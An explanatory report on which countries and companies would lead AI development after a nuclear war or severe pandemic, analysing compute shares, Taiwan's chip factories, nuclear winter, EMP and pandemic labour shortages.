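# Which actors would lead AI development after a nuclear war or severe pandemic

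## What AI leadership depends on, and who holds it now

At the end of 2026 a few American companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. This ranking depends on specialised chips, the factories that make them, power stations, skilled people, money and working governments. A large nuclear war or a severe pandemic would damage these unevenly. Some countries might lose nearly all of them and others little, so the country or company that led AI afterwards might not be the one that leads now. Few researchers have directly studied who would lead.

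Interest in the question comes mostly from people who think about the very long run. Even a war that killed a large part of humanity would probably leave survivors, some of whom would eventually resume building AI. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that AI might soon compress a century or more of technological development into ten years, while human institutions kept making decisions at their old speed. In *Better Futures* (2025), he adds that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a civilisation that survives could still fall far short of what is possible. These arguments suggest that a nuclear war might affect the distant future more by changing who builds the most powerful AI than through its direct losses, terrible as those would be.

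The step also requires that a lead in AI would turn into lasting control, and that the possible leaders differ considerably in how they would use that control, including how careful they would be about safety. Both premises are open to dispute. But even someone who rejects both has a reason to ask who would lead, because the leader would have a practical advantage during the recovery, in weapons as much as in medicine or farming.

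### Having the best models and being able to improve them

An actor leads in AI if it has the most capable models and can keep improving them. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers find those numbers through training, an enormous calculation that can run for months. Running the finished model is called inference. Inference for one user takes very little computing compared with training, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once takes a great deal. Frontier developers are the organisations whose models are the most capable available, or close to it.

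The two halves of the definition go together at present, but they might not after a catastrophe. Suppose a company survived a war with one data centre, a power supply and a copy of the best model's weights, but had no source of new chips and had lost most of its researchers. It would have the best model in the world, but a rival with an older model, a supply of chips and a staff of engineers would probably overtake it eventually.

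Unreleased models also count towards AI leadership, because the best model can be one that its maker never releases. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a study for the research group Forethought, lists a cancelled release among the recent setbacks at the frontier developer OpenAI.

One weakness of the definition is that it leaves out how many copies of a model an actor can run. Parrack gives the United States nine units of AI computing power to China's one. If China used half its unit for research and an American developer matched that, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Two countries with equally good models could therefore get very different amounts of work out of them. This matters a lot for who recovers faster. It affects leadership mainly through research, because AI systems now do part of the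 work of building their successors.

### The inputs

AI systems can't run without installed AI chips. These are processors used for AI calculations, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. The computing power they supply is called compute. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a common chip designed by the American company Nvidia. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year.

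AI leadership depends on the supply of new chips as well as the existing stock, because the stock is growing so fast that most of it is new. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the last twelve months' sales make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the compute ever sold. A country that kept every chip it had but bought no more would have 40% of the compute it could otherwise have expected after one year, and 16% after two. Almost every leading AI chip comes from the fabs (chip factories) of one company, TSMC of Taiwan, which would be close to the fighting in a war between the United States and China.

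Unlike chips, weights can be copied by anyone with access to them. Destroying one copy leaves the others intact, and a thief needs only one copy to get the whole benefit of the training. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for as long as China could wipe it out by stealing weights, copying secret methods or distilling American models (training new models on their outputs). Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are stored on so many machines in so many countries that it is hard to imagine a war destroying every copy.

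Algorithms are the methods for designing a model, choosing its training data and keeping many thousands of chips working together. Papers describe some of these methods, and the rest are in companies' code and employees' heads. Good methods reduce the number of chips needed. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Careful selection and cleaning of its training data were enough for it to match Grok 4 on several tests. Researchers find such methods and, just as important, know how to make existing ones work.

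AI leadership also depends on electricity and capital. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's 81,000 H100-equivalents draw 170 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts each, day and night. The site cost about $6.4 billion and is small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which only large, functioning economies can fund.

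State capacity is a government's ability to enforce its rules, raise resources and keep services running. It is easy to overlook because it is seldom in doubt in the leading countries. A company needs a state, or a substitute for one, to keep order so that it can pay its engineers, enforce its supply contracts, guard its buildings and draw power from a grid.

### Why losing one input can idle the rest

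It is tempting to score a country by adding things up, so many points for chips and so many for engineers. Multiplication fits better. A crude version is

progress = C^a × R^b × E^c × …

where C is compute, R is researchers, E is electricity and so on, each as a fraction of its present level, and each exponent says how strongly progress depends on that input. In a sum of eight equally weighted inputs, the loss of every chip would cost an eighth of the total. In the product it costs everything, however many researchers are still alive.

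Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87, this fits an exponent on compute of about one half. A developer that lost 90% of its compute and nothing else would then still work at about a third of its old speed. This extrapolates one rough estimate far beyond the range it came from, but it suggests that a partial loss of compute slows research less than proportionally, even though a total loss would stop it.

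Chips and electricity cannot substitute for each other at all. A data centre with all its chips and a tenth of its power can run about a tenth of its chips. The scarcer of the two limits computing capacity, so it matters where the losses fall. If the same strikes destroyed half of a country's data centres and the power stations that feed them, the other half would keep working. But if the surviving chips were in the east and the surviving power in the west, none of those chips would run until somebody moved them or repaired the power lines between the two regions.

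Some inputs can replace others given years rather than months. A capable state with money can rebuild power stations and train engineers, better algorithms can get more out of old chips, and AI systems can take over some of the researchers' work. The inputs also reinforce one another. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution magazine Freedom Frequency, describes how American developers' revenue pays for talented engineers, many of them Chinese, who also come because the Americans have more compute. Presumably, then, a developer that lost its customers would soon have trouble keeping its staff, even if its machines were undamaged.

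### Who holds the inputs at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the best source for national shares, estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The other 18% went elsewhere. The estimates rely mainly on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, explains that this method works because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. China has about 18% of the chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because of American export controls and its reliance on weaker chips.

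These are running totals over several years. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so 72% is probably a little low for the end of the year. China's figure is less certain because much of its compute is smuggled in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have had nearly 3 million H100-equivalents instead of about 2 million. Other estimates of the two countries' compute are similar. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, and Parrack estimates nine times.

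Compute shares of 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for everyone else are therefore a reasonable and slightly cautious basis for calculation. With these shares, the United States would have to lose about 86% of its compute, and China none, before the two had equal amounts.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. This figure measures something different from the 72%, because these companies also own data centres abroad. Location determines which chips bombs would hit, and the owners of the surviving chips would decide, at least at first, who may use them.

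The companies with the most chips are mostly not the ones with the best models. Of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only Google DeepMind belongs to one of the five big chip owners. A lot of AI compute does not serve the top developers, and after a disaster any government able to requisition it could use it as a reserve.

Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though the count seems to include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX. Horinger has about 7% of its capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents.

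China's position looks stronger in inputs other than chips. Adamson, Khan and colleagues, who argue from the American side in the 2025 paper *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, concede that China has several times the electricity generating capacity of the United States and produces more doctorates in science and engineering. China is behind in money, with its six leading AI companies earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and far behind in making chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory chips the figure could drop to around 1% by 2028. The American lead therefore depends mainly on chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan.

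The lead in models is much smaller than the lead in compute. Wang puts it at six to nine months over Chinese developers, and Parrack at a few months. Chinese developers also publish the best open-weight models, so six to nine months is a rough estimate of how far the models anyone can download are behind the frontier. The gap is larger if Chinese companies hold back their best work. Still, a survivor with enough chips but no secrets of its own would start perhaps a year behind today's best models.

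### Three catastrophes to keep apart

In the NATO–Russia case, NATO and Russia fight a large nuclear war and nobody strikes China. In the US–China case, the United States and China strike each other with nuclear weapons, and Taiwan lies in the war zone. In the pandemic case, a disease kills at least several hundred million people but leaves buildings and machines intact.

How much compute is exposed in each scenario depends partly on how the 18% outside the United States and China is divided, and the data on that are poor. *Europe 2031* assumes that in 2031 Europe will have 5% of world compute and the remaining countries 11%. The same proportions today would give Europe about 6% and the others about 12%.

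| Case | AI compute in countries under attack | AI compute elsewhere | Inputs under most threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO–Russia | United States and Europe, about 78% | China 10%, others about 12% | Data centres, power, researchers and governments in NATO countries |
| US–China | United States and China, 82% | 18%, less whatever is in Taiwan | The same inputs in both countries, and the supply of new chips |
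| Pandemic | None | All of it | Researchers, operating staff, money and state capacity |

Whether a nuclear war would favour China or ruin it depends so much on which countries are attacked that an average over these cases would describe none of them. If nothing in the attacked countries survived and everything elsewhere did, which is an extreme assumption, China's share of the world's compute would rise from 10% to about 45% in the NATO–Russia case and fall to zero in the US–China case.

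A nuclear war would also harm countries that stayed out of it. Soot from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the fighting, an effect known as nuclear winter. A country that nobody bombed could still lose its food imports, its export markets and eventually its government. A pandemic would not immediately change each country's share of compute, but how much those shares mattered would depend on how many people still came to work at power stations, chip factories and data centres, and on whether anyone could still pay them.

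## What a nuclear war and a severe pandemic would destroy

In a nuclear war, blast and fire destroy a few dozen square kilometres around each explosion within hours, while a fall in temperature could ruin harvests on the other side of the world for a decade. Fallout, damage to power grids and the collapse of trade are between these extremes in scale. The effects also differ in which inputs to AI they damage. Fallout can kill engineers without damaging chips, whereas a power cut only stops the chips from running.

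### Blast, fire and fallout

Blast damage depends on how many warheads explode and where. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies review ordered by Congress, describes four scenarios, the two largest being an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers and an exchange of 400. According to standard blast tables, a 100-kiloton warhead detonated at the most destructive height would wreck ordinary houses within slightly more than three kilometres, an area of about 33 square kilometres. Even if all 2,000 warheads hit the United States and no two blast areas overlapped, they would wreck houses over less than 1% of its land, though fires could burn considerably more.

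Chance alone would therefore destroy few data centres. Most losses would come from deliberate targeting, or from being close to a city, base or power station that was itself a target. Researchers, company headquarters, banks and ministries are concentrated in cities, so an attack on cities would probably kill a larger share of the people behind AI than the share of chips it destroyed. An enemy who thought AI important to the war could reverse this with a few warheads, since Colossus 2 alone holds several percent of American compute and one warhead would be enough to destroy it.

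Fallout comes mainly from explosions at or near the ground, which lift pulverised soil and buildings into the air as radioactive dust. The most dangerous dust lands downwind within about a day. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so it drops to a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. An intact data centre under the plume might be unsafe to enter for weeks, or for months in the worst spots. Its chips would be undamaged, but nobody could safely repair the power lines that supply them.

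Finer particles travel much further. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation in which about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material from a regional war eventually lands in the Southern Hemisphere. The material would be spread so thinly that people would receive much smaller doses than from a local plume. It would threaten health in distant countries more than industry.

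### Electromagnetic pulse and the grid

A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the atmosphere produces a powerful electromagnetic pulse but leaves buildings standing. Its gamma rays strip electrons from the air below, and these electrons generate the pulse. At a height of 400 kilometres, the weapon has a line of sight to the ground for about 2,200 kilometres in every direction, so one explosion could affect most of the continental United States.

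The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI 2019), which power companies fund, divides the electromagnetic pulse into three phases. The first rises within 2.5 billionths of a second to as much as 50,000 volts per metre and can damage electronics. The second resembles a nearby lightning strike, and EPRI expects it not to affect the transmission system. The third is slow and weak, at most some tens of volts per kilometre, but the voltage adds up along long power lines, and the resulting currents can damage transformers or make the grid's voltage collapse.

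Experts disagree about how long the power would stay off. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports that EPRI concluded an electromagnetic pulse could black out a region, but found no support for the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. EPRI expected minimal damage to large transformers, which are slow to replace. The digital relays that protect the lines were weaker. According to Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019), the relays mostly withstood the pulse itself but were vulnerable to surges arriving along the cables attached to them.

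The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), replied that a government relying on EPRI's methods would leave the grid without effective protection. Some readers claim more for EPRI's results than EPRI does. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, one of the institute's experts said that it had examined only the transmission system and that a pulse "would hit everything". The findings therefore don't show what would happen to power stations, or to the electronics in data centres and chip factories.

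In a large war, warheads would also hit power stations and substations directly, so long blackouts are likely in the target countries however much damage the pulse does. Backup generators would keep little AI running through them. Huawei's 170-megawatt site at Horinger would burn roughly a million litres of diesel a day, or some 30 tanker loads, at about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, and hospitals and water works would need the same fuel. Data centre staff could also run short of food. The food-supply model in *Assessing the impact of catastrophic electricity loss on the food supply chain* suggests that the United States could face famine if the grid took a year to recover from a pulse over most of the continental part of the country.

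### Lost trade, cooling and famine

A nuclear war would disrupt trade before it cooled the climate. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and cause water, power and financial systems to fail far from the fighting. AI development would lose its supply of new chips early, because Taiwan's fabs depend on machines and materials from many other countries. Taiwan also imports most of its food.

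*Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed estimate of how soot from a nuclear war would affect food production. It models six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The five smaller wars are between India and Pakistan. In the largest, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. A climate model calculates how each quantity of soot would change sunlight, temperature and rainfall. Crop and fishery models then use those changes to calculate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the catch at sea.

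Xia and colleagues then used food statistics from 2010 to estimate how many people each country could feed in the second year, once stores had run out. They assumed that countries stopped trading food and gave a survival ration to as many of their people as they could and nothing to the rest. Cropland cooled by up to 1.5°C with 5 million tonnes of soot and by up to 14.8°C with 150 million. The cooling peaked within two years and lasted more than ten. In the largest modelled war, 360 million people died from the bombs and more than 5 billion from hunger. In the worst India–Pakistan war, about 2.5 billion people starved.

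Much of the estimated starvation in the smallest war comes from assuming that trade stops. If farmers kept raising livestock as usual, 409 million people would starve, but by the same method about 350 million would starve if trade stopped and the weather stayed normal. Taiwan's harvest and catch shrink by only 13% in this scenario, yet 15.7 million of its 23.1 million people go without food, as do more than half of the people in Japan and South Korea. These figures show how much each country relies on imports, but they are poor forecasts of deaths because the world would still have enough food and rich countries would try hard to buy it. Still, they suggest that Taiwan and South Korea, two of the most important places for chips, could be in serious trouble after a war in which neither was attacked.

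With more soot, a country's latitude and its normal food surplus matter more. The table gives results for two of the scenarios, again with livestock farming unchanged. "Food" is the change in calories from the main crops and sea fish.

| Country | Food, 16 million tonnes of soot | People starving | Food, 150 million tonnes | People starving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −51% | 10% | −99.7% | 98% |
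| China | −48% | 42% | −98.6% | 99.5% |
| Russia | −64% | 56% | −99.3% | 99% |
| Argentina | +7% | 0% | −74% | 3% |
| Australia | −21% | 0% | +24% | 0% |

Australia grows more in the worst case because cooler weather suits its wheat. Argentina loses three quarters of its production but can still feed almost all its people, since it normally grows far more than they eat.

The comparison between the United States and China matters most for AI leadership. With 16 million tonnes of soot, the two countries lose about the same share of their harvest, but the share of the population that starves is four times as large in China, because Americans feed much of their grain to animals and could eat it themselves. If every country diverted half of its feed grain to people, the food available would fall by less than 1% in the United States and by 41% in China. In the NATO–Russia case, China's chips, power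 stations and researchers would be unharmed after the first month. A moderate amount of soot could remove much of that advantage in the second year, and a very large amount would ruin both countries.

These numbers could be too high, because Xia and colleagues left out most of what farmers and governments might do in response, such as moving crops towards the tropics, planting hardier varieties or growing food that needs little light. They could also be too low, because the calculation omits shortages of fuel and fertiliser and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. Nobody has much experience of farming under such skies, so *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* recommends pilot field trials.

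### How much soot would rise

All of this depends on soot reaching the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years, and sunlight heats the dark particles and lifts them further. Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot at that height would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. In the Exeter group's simulation, run on a British climate model, even a small regional war cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C, with effects lasting about six years.

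*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two main groups of researchers. University and civilian researchers, including Robock, expect burning cities to put millions of tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated a fire in detail and found that much less would get that high. The groups disagree about how much soot the fire would make and what kind of fire it would be. In a firestorm, many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and send smoke up in a single strong column. An ordinary fire front moves with the wind, and its smoke tends to stay lower.

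Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run, and that it omitted latent heat, which moisture releases when it condenses in a rising plume. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers ran the model again with a range of fuel loads and pointed out that their wind, at 2.4 metres per second, was too light to prevent a firestorm. They accepted that latent heat needed more work. In later simulations, smoke rose much higher in moist air than in dry air, which weakens the Los Alamos result, but these simulations do not establish that a modern city would burn as a firestorm.

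In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) attributes the split between weapons laboratories and universities over nuclear winter to institutional interest, arguing that the laboratories benefit when the arsenal looks usable and that nuclear winter makes using it look suicidal. Ross clearly sides with the universities. The argument gives outsiders a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it isn't evidence about the smoke a war would produce. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

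The National Academies' committee did no modelling and did not say which of the competing studies was right. It judged that the greatest uncertainties were the fires, their emissions and how people would respond. Past city fires may be poor guides to future ones because building materials and fire protection have changed. The committee also thought that a country would more likely use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

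The 150-million-tonne war therefore looks like a bad case rather than a typical one, since it puts 4,400 warheads on cities and a real attack would send many to missile silos and bases. But fewer warheads would not reduce the soot in proportion. In Xia and colleagues' scenarios, 500 warheads of the same size on Indian and Pakistani cities produce 47 million tonnes, about a third of the soot from about a ninth of the warheads. For a large war between NATO and Russia, anything from a few million tonnes to more than a hundred million seems possible on present knowledge. Over that range, the outcome for China runs from slight hunger to destruction.

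### A severe pandemic

A severe pandemic would reduce the supply of labour, because some workers would die, more would fall ill, and many would stay at home to care for relatives or avoid infection. Fear alone can cause a labour shortage. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, rice yields in Liberia fell by 12% nationally, and by up to 25% in the worst districts, though only a small share of people caught the disease.

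Whether a service fails depends on which workers are absent, so no single absence rate marks the point of failure. Suppose that running a power station involves ten specialised jobs, that three different people can do each one, and that the station stops if nobody is available for one of them. If each worker has a 20% chance of being absent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one job has nobody is about 8%. At 40% absence it is 48%, and at 60% it is 91%. The risk of failure can thus rise much faster than the absence rate. Real crews face a higher risk because people who work together infect each other.

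*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek et al., 2025) reviewed how close different services are to that point. Control-room operators in the energy sector work close together and are hard to replace. One infection can put a whole shift into quarantine, so a company without a plan could run out of operators in a few weeks. Nuclear plants also need hundreds of specialists on site every 18 to 24 months for refuelling. During COVID-19, which was mild compared with a severe pandemic, a third of American water utilities were short of staff and meat processing fell by up to 40%. Most data centres had trouble keeping enough operators and technicians even before COVID-19.

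One failure tends to cause others. Without electricity, water pumps, telephones and data centres stop once their backup fuel runs out. In a pandemic, when homes lose water and power, more people catch the disease and fewer come to work to restore these services. Mulhall and colleagues think that if the energy sector collapsed, all the other vital sectors would collapse too.

Good protective equipment could prevent this, but there is too little of it. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 27 million essential workers who cannot work from home, with a range of 14 to 48 million. They would need about 33 million high-grade respirators in the first three months. Stockpiles hold 1.5 million, and a search of every factory, shop and workplace might bring the total to 7 million. But the people who make and deliver respirators would need only about 270,000, which the national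 stockpile could probably cover, so production could grow. Governments could also house key workers at their workplaces if they had planned for it.

The sectors that Mulhall and colleagues examined do not include chip factories, but their method of counting vital workers suggests how chip factories would rank. Their strictest count includes half of the country's essential energy and telecommunications workers but only a tenth of those in critical manufacturing. A government short of respirators would give them to power stations and food plants first. Chip factories need uninterrupted supplies of electricity, clean water and imported chemicals, so they would probably stop early, partly because of government decisions. Data centres would have a stronger case for priority because everyone working from home would depend on them, though it is less clear that a government would also prioritise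 those that train AI models.

### Damage by input

The table applies this to the three reference cases. "Idled" means the thing survives but cannot work until something else returns. The two war columns assume fairly little soot, near the 5-million-tonne scenario. With 150 million tonnes of soot, famine would idle or destroy nearly everything in the northern countries within two years, including those that nobody attacked.

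| Input | NATO–Russia case | US–China case | Pandemic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips | Some destroyed and most idled in the United States and Europe; spared in China | Some destroyed and most idled in both countries; spared elsewhere | Spared, but idled where power or operators fail |
| Supply of new chips | Western fabs destroyed or idled; Asian fabs spared, but idled if trade stops | Taiwan's fabs destroyed or idled; most others idled | Fabs spared, but idled early |
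| Model weights | Open weights spared; some secret weights destroyed | Same | Spared |
| Researchers | Many killed in NATO countries; spared in China | Many killed in both countries | Some killed; many idled by illness or fear |
| Electricity | Partly destroyed and widely idled in NATO countries; spared in China | Partly destroyed and widely idled in both countries | Plants spared, but idled if too few operators come to work |
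| Money | Largely destroyed in NATO countries; reduced in China by lost exports | Largely destroyed in both countries; reduced elsewhere | Reduced everywhere |
| State capacity | Badly damaged in NATO countries; spared in China while food lasts | Badly damaged in both countries | Weakened everywhere, most where services fail |

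## Taiwan's chip factories in a great-power war

New chips are probably the easiest input to AI development to cut off, because most of the supply passes through Taiwan, about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast. A war over Taiwan could stop that supply even if no nuclear weapons were used. A nuclear war between NATO and Russia could eventually stop it too, by destroying the companies that provide machines to Taiwan's chip factories.

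### How companies make an AI chip

Engineers at Nvidia or one of its rivals specify what an AI chip must do, and software turns the specification into a layout of tens of billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that carry out calculations. A fab then reproduces the layout on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across.

The hardest part is lithography, which prints the pattern on the wafer. A machine bounces extreme ultraviolet light off a patterned plate called a mask. Mirrors then shrink the image and project it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, add new material and polish it flat, and the wafer goes back for its next layer. The sequence has hundreds of steps and takes about three months. Each generation of the process is named in nanometres, though the names no longer measure any part of the chip. According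 to Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, moving from 5 to 3 nanometres raises the number of transistors per square millimetre from about 185 million to 315 million.

Experience counts most in the yield, which is the share of chips that work. If defects land at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that escape them all is

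yield = e^(−A × D)

A phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre, and the largest AI dies (single pieces cut from the wafer) cover about 8. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of the phone chips and 45% of the AI dies work. At 0.3 defects, those shares fall to 74% and 9%. Designers reduce the losses by adding spare circuits, but a new fab with the right machines and inexperienced staff might still make decent phone chips and very few working AI chips.

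The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside it to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts them on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. Contract manufacturers then build the finished packages into servers.

The market shares in the table come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain. Most of the company names come from *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

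| Step | Main holders | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and others | United States |
| Design software | Three firms with 74% of the market | Mostly the United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | TSMC, nearly all | Mostly Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea |
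| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Mostly Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Wistron and others | Taiwanese firms with plants in several countries |

Every step in making a chip is essential, so a country that built its own fabs but still sent its dies to Taiwan for packaging would gain little security.

### TSMC and its rivals in 2026

TSMC had 72.5% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips. *Artificial Intelligence* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, so that share is probably a little lower now.

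TSMC has no spare capacity. Its revenue is on course to grow by 44% this year (Chen 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*), and its chairman told reporters in June that customers wanted more than it could supply (Lisa Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). If one of its plants closed, the others could not take over the work without dropping other customers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that only two or three plants run the 5-nanometre process behind most AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that all the main families of AI chips are moving to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process in 2026.

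The most important fabs outside Taiwan are TSMC's own in Arizona. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) describes a plan for ten fabs and two packaging plants, much of which is still to come. The first fab started volume production in late 2024 on a 4-nanometre process, a refinement of the 5-nanometre generation that AI designers are leaving. The older process would hardly matter in a war, because chips with a two-year-old design would still be far better than none. Packaging is the bigger weakness, because in 2025 AI wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged.

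President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, says chipmaking in Arizona is unlikely to make a meaningful difference by then, because the state is short of workers and water. It also says Taiwan supplies much more than chips, and that Nvidia's newest system relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers.

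Two other companies, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, have leading-edge fabs. Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren't running the same race anymore* describes Intel's execution as erratic and Samsung's yields as limited. Limited yields would be especially costly for large AI dies, as the yield formula shows. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, showed its first 2-nanometre transistors in 2025 and planned mass production for 2027, so it has yet to prove that it can make AI chips in volume.

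China's best fabs belong to SMIC. Hart puts SMIC's best stable process one or two generations behind TSMC, which seems generous because it is a 7-nanometre process and TSMC has since introduced 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes. *'Not afraid': TSMC brushes off mainland chip rivals amid AI boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that mainland companies are adding capacity for older kinds of chip. The added capacity helps China's car and appliance makers far more than its AI developers.

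### Stopping production without hitting a fab

A blockade would disrupt chipmaking mainly by cutting off imports. Finished AI chips are light and valuable enough to export by air, but fuel and bulk chemicals have to arrive by sea. Taiwan imports some 95% of its energy. It generates nearly half of its electricity from imported natural gas and stores less than two weeks' supply. Coal stocks would last longer, so the government could keep part of the grid running for some weeks. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and the government would have to weigh its fabs' needs against those of hospitals, water pumps and cold storage on an island that also imports most of its food. A sudden power cut would be worse than a planned shutdown because it could ruin much of the three months' worth of wafers in progress at any time.

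An attacker could also slow chip production without blockading Taiwan. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 interview with two semiconductor policy experts, one points out that cyberattacks on the power grid could do this, although fabs have some backup power.

The fabs also depend on constant help from abroad. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that no country can make advanced chips alone, because the lithography machines come from the Netherlands, the light-sensitive coatings from Japan and much of the design software from the United States. It argues that losing any one of these would stop production. Each loss would eventually do so, but some would take longer than others. A fab can keep making existing designs without new software. Chemicals would run out in weeks or months, depending on stocks. The machines would fail one by one for lack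 of spare parts and specialists. Yadav and Reason think the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them, and ASML keeps its own engineers beside TSMC's production lines for this reason.

In the NATO–Russia case, this dependence matters more than any blockade. ASML is in the Netherlands, its mirrors come from Germany, and several makers of other chip machines are American. If the war destroyed these companies, TSMC would still have its fabs, but it would get no new lithography machines and its supply of parts would shrink. Stripping some machines to repair others would probably keep reduced output going for a few years. Yadav and Reason report that TSMC owned about half of all ASML's machines, so it would have more machines to strip than any other chipmaker.

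Engineers might leave before any of this happened. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned that an invasion would make the company's fabs "not operable". IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* links his warning to the likely flight of engineers and the loss of outside support. ChinaTalk's guests think the workforce is worth more than the buildings and that training a new workforce could take a generation.

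### Destroying the fabs

TSMC's most advanced Taiwanese plants are mainly in or near Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung. A 100-kiloton warhead wrecks houses over about 33 square kilometres, far more than an industrial park covers, and a clean room full of precisely aligned mirrors is much more delicate than a house. Four warheads would therefore be enough to end most of the world's production of leading AI chips. Conventional missiles could also do this, and so could stray ones, because an invasion force would probably land on the west coast, where the fabs are.

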